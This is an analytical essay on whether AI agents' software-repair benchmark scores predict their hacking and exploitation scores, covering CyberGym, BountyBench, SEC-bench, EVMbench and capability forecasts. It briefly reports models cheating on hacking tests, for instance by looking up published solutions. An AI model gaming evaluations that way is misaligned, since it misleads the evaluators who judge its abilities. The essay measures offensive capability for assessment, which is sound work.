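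The purpose-built designs benefit from counting a challenge as solved if any of three runs succeeded. The single agent averaged 15.0 challenges per run, rising to 16.7 with the reviewer and 17.7 with the planner as well, so Claude Code did slightly better than any of them on a like-for-like count. It took about 46 steps per challenge and cost $1.26, compared with 24 steps and $0.59 for the design with a planner. The comparison also changes the model along with the scaffold, so Opus 4.5 might have done better still in one of the purpose-built designs, or GPT-5 worse in Claude Code. The choice of model matters, because the single agent solved only 9 challenges with GPT-4.1.

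The purpose-built designs differed more in consistency than in how many challenges they could solve. The single agent solved the same 12 challenges in all three runs, the version with a reviewer 14, and the version with a planner 16. Claude Code has no comparable figure because it ran only once. Counting only the best of three runs would have hidden this difference, but reliability matters a great deal to an intruder who cannot reset the target.

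Claude Code and the best purpose-built design failed in mostly the same categories. Recognising the vulnerability was the main obstacle. The planner identified it correctly in 23 challenges, and the agent then solved 19 of those. In three of the other four, the attack needed a web browser, which neither system had, so better error recovery would probably not have helped.

Other shared failures look more like problems of adaptation. On challenges where the weakness lay in the application's rules, such as the order in which users could do things, both systems kept searching for common technical flaws instead of working out how the application was meant to behave. This resembles a false belief about the target. Another challenge required several simultaneous actions. Claude Code could have run actions in parallel, but it did not identify the need to.

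The single agent also tended to stray from useful findings. In one run, it confirmed a usable weakness by its ninth step, then made several irrelevant checks before returning to the weakness and succeeding. In another, it found a way past a filter by step 31 but never used it, and spent much of the remaining run searching image files for the flag. A count of corrected errors would miss this problem, because the agent had the right idea and abandoned it.

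Bouchari and colleagues also counted how often the reviewer rejected an action. They suggest that agents that fail tend to get stuck in a loop of rejection and revision. The rejection rates give this only limited support, since in the design without a planner, the reviewer rejected 14% of steps on solved medium-difficulty challenges and 16% on unsolved ones. Failed runs had more rejections mainly because they lasted longer. The reviewer stepped in before an action ran, so these figures measure how often it prevented a questionable step, not how well the agent recovered after one.

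Some hacking scores include passes in which the agent never broke in. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 tasks and found that 37.1% of passes under ordinary instructions involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Bouchari and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing challenges without public solutions, so their results are a better guide to what the agents worked out for themselves.

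### The same model in different scaffolds

The CyberGym study separates the effect of the scaffold from that of the model more cleanly. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in two coding scaffolds, OpenHands and OpenAI's Codex CLI, and in two built for CTFs, EnIGMA and the Cybench agent. All four had similar success rates with a budget of about $2 per task. OpenHands often chained several commands together, while the CTF scaffolds relied more on writing scripts.

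Together the four scaffolds solved 18.4% of the tasks, almost twice as many as the best one alone. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the scaffolds have complementary strengths. But running one scaffold four times would also have produced some of the increase, because a model does not solve exactly the same tasks each time. If each scaffold had a 9.4% chance of solving each task, roughly GPT-4.1's success rate in OpenHands, four independent attempts would together solve about 33%. The actual total was much lower, so the scaffolds solved many of the same tasks, probably because some tasks are easy for all of them. Measuring how much the scaffolds complement each other would require comparing the 18.4% with the combined total from four runs of one scaffold.

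More recent models show a similar pattern. On *Cyber Model Arena*, a leaderboard from the security company Wiz, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 47.0% in Google's own coding agent, Gemini CLI, and 44.7% in Claude Code. The gap was wider in some categories, with Gemini CLI ahead by 7.7 points on code vulnerabilities and Claude Code ahead by 5.3 points on API security. In Claude Code, the newer Opus 4.7 scored 43.8%, lower than Opus 4.6 at 47.6%.

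So a scaffold designed for programming can support hacking about as well as one designed for CTFs. Both let a model run commands, read the output and write scripts. The result does not show that the model learned to hack by learning to repair code, because general models train on many kinds of material, including text about security, and any of it could account for their results.

### CyberGym's current scores and faults

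CyberGym was hard in 2025 and is nearly saturated now. Security company depthfirst's post *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* reports that Anthropic's Mythos reached 83.1% in April 2026 and that several companies have since claimed more than 90%. 快科技's *OpenAI“抓虫AI”登顶测试榜 能发现漏洞更能一键打补丁* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security researchers, scored 85.6% in June. General models have also reached the top of other hacking benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench.

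Ordinary coding agents have improved too. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) ran Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in Claude Code, and it scored 85.3%, almost the same as OpenAI's specialised model. It had more generous conditions than the 2025 agents, with up to four hours per task and no limit on turns. Even so, the design of coding agents evidently does not hold a strong model back on this test. The 2025 comparisons used repair-trained models that solved few hacking tasks of any kind, and repair training might affect a much stronger model differently.

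Memorised answers seem to have had little effect on early CyberGym scores, unlike SWE-bench scores. Wang and colleagues compared four models' results on flaws disclosed before and after each model's training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 11.9% of the older flaws and 12.5% of the newer ones. GPT-4.1 fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, but with only 142 newer flaws the difference could be chance. The newest flaws in the benchmark date from April 2025, so current models' training data probably covers the whole period, and this check would no longer work.

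There is also a little evidence that CyberGym scores predict success outside the benchmark. Wang and colleagues had two models search 431 current projects for unknown flaws, and confirmed 7 distinct flaws found by GPT-4.1 and 22 found by GPT-5. GPT-5 had also scored higher on the benchmark with high reasoning, but with only two models, this shows only that they ranked in the same order on both tasks.

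Ding and Wu found faults in how the benchmark defines and checks success. They compared each task's description, patch, program versions and original crash report, and judged them inconsistent in 338 of the 1,507 tasks (22.4%). In 205 of those tasks, the supposedly fixed version still contained a flaw that matched the description. An agent could find that flaw and still fail, because its input would crash both versions. In another 110, the description and patch both pointed to a different flaw from the one that caused the original crash. The remaining 23 had a misleading description or an unrelated patch.

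They also checked whether GLM-5.3's 1,286 passing inputs had triggered the intended flaw. They judged that 89 had triggered a different one and lacked enough evidence to judge another 10. Excluding these 99 lowers the model's score from 85.3% to 78.8%. Fixing the task materials would not solve the whole problem, because 39 of the 1,052 passes on tasks with no detected inconsistency also involved a different flaw.

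These figures come from one run of one model. Language models did most of the auditing, and people have not independently validated the judgments about which flaw each input triggered. The labels for inconsistent materials have somewhat better support, because a blind review of 90 tasks changed only two of them. depthfirst noticed similar faults in its own work and argues that a difference between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning for the benchmark more than better hacking. The faults are unlikely to explain the gap between 2.0% and 17.9% in 2025, but they could easily reverse the ranking of two leading models today.

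Accidental passes also make recovery harder to measure. One task concerned a flaw in how a font library reads a certain kind of table. GLM-5.3's input contained no such table and crashed a different part of the library. It passed because the patched version happened to include a separate fix for that second flaw. The agent could test its input only on the vulnerable version, where any crash looked like success, so it would have had to notice that the crash was in the wrong place. An agent that noticed this and went on to trigger the intended flaw would have received the same score.

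## Patching and exploiting the same vulnerabilities

The comparisons so far tested repair and hacking on different software, so a model could do better at one because its tasks were easier. The 2025 benchmark BountyBench addresses this by having the same agents patch and exploit the same flaws. It covers 40 vulnerabilities in 25 real systems, all from bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. The rewards ranged from $10 to $30,485.

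### How BountyBench scores the two tasks

In the exploit task, the agent gets the full report on the flaw, the source code and a running copy of the system. It also gets the script that will check its work, and it can test its exploit before submitting it. The agent succeeds if the script confirms that the exploit had the reported effect.

In the patch task, the agent edits the source code to remove a known flaw. The patch must stop a working exploit, and the system must still pass its own tests and health checks. The second condition rules out crude fixes such as deleting the vulnerable feature. Because some tests give inconsistent results, the evaluators ran them three times and kept the best score.

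Each agent had up to three attempts at a task and stopped at its first success. Both scores are therefore close to pass@3.

The table lists the eight agents in BountyBench's main results. The five custom agents share a simpler scaffold that the benchmark's developers built. "o3-high" is OpenAI's o3 model set to high reasoning effort. Tied agents each receive the average of the ranks they occupy.

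| Agent | Patch (%) | Exploit (%) | Patch rank | Exploit rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI, o3-high | 90.0 | 47.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 6.25 |
| Codex CLI, o4-mini | 90.0 | 32.5 | 1.5 | 8 | 42.25 |
| Claude Code | 87.5 | 57.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Custom, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.0 | 67.5 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Custom, GPT-4.1 | 50.0 | 55.0 | 5.5 | 3 | 6.25 |
| Custom, DeepSeek-R1 | 50.0 | 37.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 1 |
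| Custom, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.0 | 40.0 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Custom, o3-high | 35.0 | 37.5 | 8 | 6.5 | 2.25 |

These results are evidence against using an agent's patch score to estimate its exploit score. The two Codex CLI agents each patched 90% of the flaws, but one exploited 47.5% and the other 32.5%.

### Working out the rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. With n agents, and d standing for the difference between an agent's two ranks, the usual formula is

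$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The squared differences in the table add up to 72, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 72)/(8 × 63), or about 0.14. Correcting for tied ranks lowers it to 0.13. In this group, the agents' patching ranks barely predict their exploitation ranks.

That conclusion depends heavily on one agent, Codex CLI with o4-mini, which tied for first on patching and came last on exploiting. It accounts for more than half of the total of 72, and the correlation among the other seven agents is 0.63. The table's omission of two custom agents may also lower the correlation. BountyBench's abstract includes these agents, which run Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick, and gives lower minimum scores on both tasks than the table does. If those two agents came last on both tasks, the correlation across all ten would be about 0.56.

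Even with eight unrelated agents, an observed correlation of 0.13 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from roughly −0.6 to 0.8. This sample provides less information than that, because o3 appears twice, two agents share Codex CLI and five share the custom scaffold. Among those five, the correlation is 0.71. That fits the idea that better models are better at both tasks, but five agents are too few to establish it.

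The exploit ranking is also unreliable. Each task is worth 2.5 points, so o4-mini was only two tasks behind the pair above it. BountyBench estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the systems and flaws in its own data. Both Codex CLI agents were clearly ahead of all five custom agents on patching, but on exploiting, every agent's 95% interval overlapped every other's.

### The same model in two scaffolds

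The large gap between patching and exploiting appears mostly in the three coding agents, which on average patched 89% of the flaws and exploited 46%. The five custom agents averaged 48% and 47.5%, so the coding scaffolds were associated with much better patching but no better exploiting.

o3-high gives the cleanest comparison because it ran in both kinds of scaffold. Moving it from the custom scaffold to Codex CLI raised its patch score from 35% to 90%, but its exploit score only from 37.5% to 47.5%. In the custom scaffold, it scored slightly higher on exploiting than on patching, so patching's 42.5-point lead in Codex CLI cannot be a fixed property of the model.

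The results for Claude are similar, assuming Claude Code ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the only Anthropic model for which BountyBench lists a training cutoff. Claude Code scored 27.5 points higher than the custom Claude agent on patching and 10 points lower on exploiting.

BountyBench attributes part of the difference to editing tools. Codex CLI has a tool that checks a patch before applying it and returns a clear message if something is wrong, while the custom agents had to edit files with general commands. In one patch task, the custom GPT-4.1 agent spent many steps failing to apply its own change. The agent failed to correct malformed actions, and a better tool could have prevented this without any improvement in the model's judgement.

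Many of the custom agents' patches broke something else. The custom GPT-4.1 agent stopped the exploit in 34 of the 40 tasks, but the system passed its checks in only 20 of those. The custom Claude agent also stopped the exploit in 34 tasks and kept the system working in 24. With Codex CLI, o4-mini stopped it in 39 and kept the system working in 36. If the benchmark had checked only whether the exploit still worked, the custom agents would have looked much closer to the coding agents.

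Tools may not explain the whole difference, because the custom agents also had limits that the coding agents didn't. They could call the model at most 50 times, with a maximum of 8,192 input tokens and 8,192 output tokens. Codex CLI also refused for safety reasons 14.1% of the time with o3-high and 11.2% with o4-mini, compared with 0.37% for o3-high in the custom scaffold. Refusals may therefore account for some of Codex CLI's failures to exploit flaws. Claude Code never refused, but its success rate was still 30 percentage points higher for patching than for exploiting.

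### What the pairing controls for

Using the same flaws for both tasks rules out several explanations for the gap. The agent faces the same programming language, amount of code and underlying mistake whether it is patching or exploiting, so more obscure software in the exploit set cannot explain a low exploit score.

Pairing the tasks does not make them equally hard, because a patch must preserve everything else the system does, while an exploit needs to work only once. The exploit task also gives agents the most important information, a report describing the flaw. When BountyBench's agents had to find a flaw without any description, the best succeeded in 12.5% of cases. The custom Claude agent's success rate fell from 67.5% with the report to 5% without it. An intruder without a report would face many false leads that the exploit task removes.

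The totals also don't show whether patching a particular flaw makes an agent more likely to exploit it. Codex CLI with o3-high patched 36 of the 40 flaws and exploited 19, so at least 15 must appear in both groups even if the two skills are unrelated.

Neither score measures recovery, although agents did recover from errors in some runs. The custom Claude agent tested its program before submitting it in 20 of its 27 successful exploit runs. In one, it worked out from an error message that its account lacked a permission its plan depended on, dropped that part of the plan and eventually succeeded. The custom Gemini agent began with a similar program but submitted it without testing it, and failed.

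BountyBench attributes Claude's strong exploit score to this habit of testing and revising, which it links to the model's thinking mode. That is plausible, but the paper does not compare Claude with and without thinking, or report how often Claude tested its work in failed runs. If Claude tested just as often when it failed, the 20 successes would be weak evidence that testing helps. The Gemini agent's failure is not evidence of poor recovery, because the agent never saw the error.

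### SEC-bench

*SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on two tasks using the same 200 known vulnerabilities in C and C++ software. In one, the agent must write a proof of concept, which is an input that triggers the flaw and produces the right type of memory error in the right place. In the other, the agent must write a patch that compiles and stops the error. A proof of concept only shows that the flaw is real, so writing one covers less of an attack than BountyBench's exploit task.

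Lee and colleagues ran three models in each of three coding scaffolds on 80 of the vulnerabilities. Each cell gives the percentage patched, then the percentage triggered.

| Scaffold | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 33.8 / 12.5 | 26.2 / 3.8 | 31.2 / 10.0 |
| OpenHands | 31.2 / 8.8 | 15.0 / 2.5 | 12.5 / 5.0 |
| Aider | 20.0 / 1.2 | 11.2 / 0.0 | 17.5 / 1.2 |

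In SEC-bench, all nine combinations of model and scaffold patched more flaws than they triggered. The same was true on the full set of 200, where the best scores were 34.0% for patching and 18.0% for triggering. The rank correlation across the nine combinations is about 0.77, far higher than in BountyBench. One likely reason is that all three SEC-bench scaffolds were built for coding, while only some of BountyBench's agents had good editing tools.

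The 0.77 correlation is still weak evidence of a specific link between patching and exploiting, because general differences in quality between models and scaffolds could produce most of it. Claude had the best patch score in every scaffold, and SWE-agent had the best score with every model on both tasks. Many of the trigger scores also rest on very few successes, with Aider's three results representing one, zero and one successful tasks. When Lee and colleagues ran one evaluation of SWE-agent with o3-mini five times, the success rate averaged 30.0% with a standard deviation of 7.9 points, which is enough to reorder several rows of the table.

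The failures in SEC-bench suggest that more revision does not always help. About 62% of OpenHands's patching failures were malformed patches, which Lee and colleagues link to repeated attempts that left the patch far too large. In one case, OpenHands changed about 7,000 lines where the other scaffolds changed fewer than ten. Other agents ran out of budget while trying to fix compilation errors their own patches introduced.

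### Whether the gap persists in newer models

Patch scores on SEC-bench have since risen close to the maximum. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *PatchBench* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, passed 97.3% of the patch tasks in a 300-task version of SEC-bench. However, SEC-bench accepts a patch if it stops one known crash. On Shen and colleagues' own benchmark, the three best agents passed that kind of check more than 97% of the time but solved only about half of the tasks under stricter tests. The size of any gap between patching and exploiting therefore depends partly on how strictly the evaluator checks the patches.

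The gap reversed on the benchmark described in OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026). Agents had to find, patch or exploit serious flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. The flaws came from 40 security audits, and agents did best at exploiting them. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on the exploit task, up from 33.3% for GPT-5 about six months earlier. OpenAI says this is because the exploit task has an explicit goal, so the agent can keep trying until it has taken the funds, whereas the patch task requires it to remove a subtle flaw without breaking anything else.

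Unlike in BountyBench, agents in EVMbench normally have to find a flaw themselves before they can patch or exploit it. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) reports that hints raised one agent's exploit score from 65.2% to 95.7%, and that GPT-5.2 reached 90.2% on patching once it was told which mechanism was broken. With that help, little of the gap between patch and exploit scores remains. EVMbench also pairs the two tasks more loosely than BountyBench does, because its exploit task uses only a subset of the flaws.

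Peng and colleagues did not rerun the patch task, reasoning that most of its difficulty lies in finding the flaw. They tested 15 combinations of model, scaffold and settings on both finding and exploiting flaws, and the rank correlation between the two scores is about −0.2. Gemini 3 Pro was the worst of the 15 at finding flaws but tied for fourth at exploiting them. If finding flaws is a fair substitute for patching them, this is another case where ranking on one task did not predict ranking on the other. However, the exploit scores are based on only 24 flaws and vary a lot between evaluations. GPT-5.3-Codex scored no higher than 49.7% in the rerun.

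Success on EVMbench did not carry over to recent real incidents either. Peng and colleagues tested five agents on 22 attacks that happened after the models were released, allowing six hours for each. None of the 110 runs produced a profitable exploit, although the best agent identified the flaw in 65% of the incidents it was graded on. Common failures included giving up after repeated failed transactions and never settling on a plan. Those look like failures to adapt, but some agents also lacked knowledge of how the contracts interacted, which persistence alone would not have supplied. The tests date from March 2026, and several generations of models have appeared since.

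The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, reports results for a wider range of models in *CRSBench Results*. Five agents had to find 51 vulnerabilities by triggering them, then fix the ones they found. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 found 92% and fixed 89% of those. Gemini CLI with the smaller Gemini 3 Flash found only 61% but fixed 94% of those. The rank correlation between the two rates across the five agents is 0.2. This probably understates the true relation, because an agent that finds only the easier vulnerabilities has an easier set to fix.

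Patch scores may also have become too similar to predict much. In a separate test, OpenSSF asked three leading coding agents, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to patch all the vulnerabilities in its benchmark. Their success rates were 86.3%, 87.3% and 86.6%. Scores this close cannot predict which agent is the best attacker, even if patching and attacking are related skills.

In November 2026, agents were still much better at understanding flaws than exploiting them on at least one hard benchmark. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao et al., 2026) gave agents compiled versions of a program from before and after a security fix, without the source code or a description of the flaw. The best agent identified the flaw in 88% of 100 tasks but exploited it in only 20%. Refusals are unlikely to explain the difference, because the researchers had turned off the models' safeguards for the main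 experiments. The benchmark has no patch task, but an agent that can work out what a fix changed has much of the information it would need to write a patch.

Some newer benchmarks combine the two abilities in a way that hides how they are related. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) gives a single accuracy figure for finding and patching security bugs, and the top three models scored between 77.9% and 80.4% in November. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger set of vulnerabilities for paired comparisons, with 920 from 139 projects, and its tasks run from discovery through a proof of concept to a patch.

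## Whether coding and hacking scores rise together across models

The paired benchmarks covered fewer than ten agents each, too few to settle whether models rank in the same order on coding and hacking. Researchers who forecast AI progress have collected scores for more models, and in that larger set coding and hacking scores clearly rise together. Much of this is probably because newer and larger models are better at nearly everything. If so, a coding score predicts poorly which of two similar models is better at hacking.

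### Sixteen models on both benchmarks

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested models on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. Every model used the same simple scaffold, which had a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, with a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. Sixteen models have scores on both benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 solved nothing on either, while the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first on both, with 33.1% on SWE-bench Verified and 20% on Cybench.

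Across the 16 models, the correlation between the two scores is 0.89, where 1 would mean the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. The rank correlation is 0.86.

The correlation is weaker among models of similar strength, falling to 0.55 for the seven that scored between 11% and 21% on SWE-bench Verified. With so few models, the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9. These seven solved between two and six of Cybench's 40 tasks, so solving one more task could change a model's rank.

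Pimpale and colleagues also used Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, as a measure of general ability. If general ability, as measured by Elo, fully explained why coding and hacking scores rise together, the two scores should be unrelated among models with the same rating. For the 13 models with all three figures, the correlation between coding and hacking scores is still about 0.80 after controlling for Elo.

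That looks like a more specific link between coding and hacking, but it depends heavily on the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did much better on both benchmarks than their ratings suggest. Without them, the correlation is about 0.43, which is not distinguishable from zero with 11 models. My best explanation for the Claude results is that both benchmarks depend on skill at working through long series of commands, which votes on chat answers probably measure badly.

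### General ability as a common cause

Research group Epoch AI has studied how far a single ability accounts for benchmark scores in general. In Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the data consist of 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D, then fits

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

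Here σ is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a score between 0 and 1, and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

This single number predicts most scores fairly well, but SWE-bench Verified is one of the exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on it than expected from its general capability, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. Ho and colleagues also tried to predict how long a task each model could complete, using measurements from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Their capability number explained 85% of the variation. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified scores alone were less accurate than always guessing the average, although the samples were small.

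Another way to look for a general factor is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures as much of the difference between models as possible. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captures about half the variance. The share is higher in studies of other benchmarks and models. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79.4% for recent leading models, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. Even in the latter study, scores on HumanEval and a test of difficult general knowledge had a correlation of only 0.04.

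Epoch AI's analysis shows that repair scores follow general ability, but it provides little direct evidence about whether hacking scores do. None of the 12 benchmarks that supply 80% of the weight in its first component tests hacking.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor. One deep ability may improve performance on everything, or developers may be working on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. Epoch AI sees a hint of the second explanation in a smaller component that separates Claude models, which are strong at agent tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, from the rest. If developers do improve each ability separately, training on repair need not improve recovery.

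Comparing models released at different times also inflates correlations. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as coding or mathematics, and 0.68 between those in different categories. It warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

An invented dataset shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose developers release four models in each of three generations, with the following scores.

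| Invented generation | Coding scores of four models (%) | Hacking scores of the same four, in order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10, 12, 14, 16 | 6, 10, 4, 8 |
| Second | 40, 42, 44, 46 | 26, 30, 24, 28 |
| Third | 70, 72, 74, 76 | 56, 60, 54, 58 |

The correlation between coding and hacking scores is 0.98 across all 12 invented models but exactly zero within each generation. Someone who knows that a model scored 44% on coding can infer that it belongs to the second generation and closely estimate its hacking score at about 27%. But coding scores don't help identify which model in a generation is best at hacking. The repair-trained models that did badly on CyberGym are real examples of models that score high on coding but lack the hacking ability that usually accompanies such scores.

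### Leading models in 2026

The table shows more recent percentages from *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. PortBench is a private coding test in which models rewrite a program in another language, CTF-Archive is a set of difficult CTF tasks, and ExploitBench tests how far a model can get in exploiting known browser flaws.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench | CTF-Archive | ExploitBench |
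|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 89.6 | 80.1 | 65.6 | 57.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 60.7 | 48.4 | 38.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 | 70.5 | 40.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 | 41.7 | 39.3 | 21.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6 | 43.8 | 32 (estimated) | – |

The rank correlation between SWE-bench Verified and CTF-Archive scores is 0.7 across the five models. Most of the agreement comes from GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored below the other three on both benchmarks. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified but scored 22 points lower on CTF-Archive, and both gaps are well outside the margins of error. CAISI had turned off the system-level safeguards on these two models, so refusals are a less likely explanation for Opus 4.8's lower CTF-Archive score.

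But the two models rank in the same order on PortBench, a coding test, as on CTF-Archive. The reversal may therefore be specific to SWE-bench Verified rather than a general divide between coding and hacking. Memorised fixes could explain it, because SWE-bench Verified is public and PortBench is private. The two coding tests also require different kinds of coding, which could explain it too. A comparison of two models cannot separate these explanations.

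Models with similar repair scores can also have very different hacking scores. In CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, Opus 4.6 scored 79% on SWE-bench Verified and GPT-5.5 scored 81%, but on CTF-Archive they scored 46% and 71%.

CAISI also combines results from several domains into one scale, much as Ho and colleagues do, and has a separate scale for hacking. GLM-5.2's overall score was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Its hacking score matched that of Opus 4.6, released two months later, so its general ability was a good rough guide to its hacking ability.

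Standard benchmarks were a worse guide to hacking ability for Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that it typically matched or trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on those benchmarks, though with some brittleness. It scored 32% on ExploitBench in tests by UK AISI / CAISI (2026). It never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

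### Time horizons for software and hacking

Time horizons provide a common scale by comparing models with people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it can complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. They estimate it by fitting

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

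where p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time, h is the horizon and β sets how quickly success falls on longer tasks. On 170 software and research tasks, the horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months.

AISI uses the same approach for hacking, but with an 80% success rate. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the hacking horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks over a similar period. At these rates, the hacking horizon grows about 14-fold in 18 months and the software horizon about 20-fold, so the best models have improved at a similar pace in both areas.

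Similar growth rates don't show that the model with the longest software horizon also has the longest hacking horizon. The rates are measured across the leading models over time, so they have the same weakness as the invented data.

The horizons depend heavily on whose completion times are used for comparison. Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, describes a June 2025 estimate of 6 minutes for the best models on hacking tasks, based on five benchmarks and one attempt per task. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) estimated about an hour from a live competition in March 2025, using the median participant's time. The agents and tasks also differed, but the choice of people alone can change an estimate greatly. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix software issues as the code's regular maintainers.

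Even for software alone, the measured trend depends on the test. Among models released in 2024, Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with every 143 days on their own tasks. One likely reason is that the benchmark's time estimates were too low for its easiest problems, which made weaker models' horizons look too short.

### Checking the forecasts

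Pimpale and colleagues made forecasts that can now be checked. They fitted a straight line from release date to Elo and an S-shaped curve from Elo to each benchmark score. When they tested this method on earlier data from six other benchmarks, its typical error for leading models was 9.5 percentage points, but some of the test forecasts were for only two months ahead.

For January 2026, Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified of 87% with the best scaffolds and 54% with a simple one. The first forecast was about 6 points too high, since the top score was still 80.9% in February. The second was much too low, since Opus 4.6, released in February, scored 79% with a standard agent in CAISI's tests. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method ignored the gains from letting models reason for longer, which probably explains much of the second error.

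Their Cybench forecasts for the same month were 66% and 55%. TakeOverBench's *Cyber-offense* lists a best score of 55%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The entry had not been updated for six months, so the true best score may have been higher.

Pimpale and colleagues forecast that models with the best scaffolds would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026 and on Cybench around December 2026. The first forecast was close: Mythos Preview, released in April, scored 89.6% on SWE-bench Verified in CAISI's test. Notes published by jc-aiwiki on an Epoch AI analysis say the same model essentially saturated Cybench. If that means it scored at least 90%, hacking progress was about eight months ahead of the central forecast, at the edge of its 95% interval.

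The method therefore roughly predicted the rise in coding scores but not how quickly hacking scores would catch up. Predicting 2026 hacking scores from the 2024 relationship between the two would have given wrong results.

Other forecasts were also too low. Ho and colleagues found that extending the trend in general capability from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, when reasoning models became common. In November 2025, AISI estimated the hacking doubling time at eight months, which implies growth of about 2.8 times a year. Its February estimate implies 5.9 times, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that trend. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an intermediate doubling time of 5.7 months, estimated by Lyptus Research.

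### Repeating actions that have already failed

Some early evidence suggests that one part of error recovery improved along with general ability. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, and assigned each a main type of failure. Repeating actions that had already failed was the main failure in 12 of the GPT-4 runs and 2 of the o1 runs, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

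Premature abandonment, another recovery problem, accounted for 8 of GPT-4's failures and 16 of o1's. An agent that gives up avoids repeating its mistake but hasn't recovered from it. The two sets of failures are also hard to compare because o1 succeeded at more tasks, so the ones it failed were harder. Neither count includes successful runs, so they don't show how often either model made an error and then corrected it.

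Repair scores rose over the same period. Pimpale and colleagues measured SWE-bench Verified scores of 17.1% for a later version of GPT-4 Turbo and 34.2% for o1. This fits with better repair and better recovery going together, but o1 was also better at reasoning, using tools and writing code. Any of these could have reduced the repeated failures, and METR's sampled tasks were not chosen to isolate recovery in hacking.

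### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark can help predict performance elsewhere only if models get different scores on it. On the curve used by Ho and colleagues, scores get closer together as they approach 100%. With α set to 1, a model one unit more capable than another might score 73% instead of 50% on a moderately difficult benchmark, but 99.3% instead of 98.2% on an easy one. A few faulty tests could hide the gap on the easy benchmark.

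Several hacking tests have reached this point. AISI's set of shorter tasks includes six that would take a human expert at least eight hours. Even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of the six on every attempt. AISI keeps the limit partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a time horizon. In CAISI's July test, the leading models still had different scores on ExploitBench, but GPT-6 Astra has since reached 100%.

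Evaluators are building harder hacking tests. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that the testing company Irregular released one in June that includes tasks such as gaining higher privileges and reaching a restricted network. But a harder hacking test cannot fix the lack of variation in models' repair scores.

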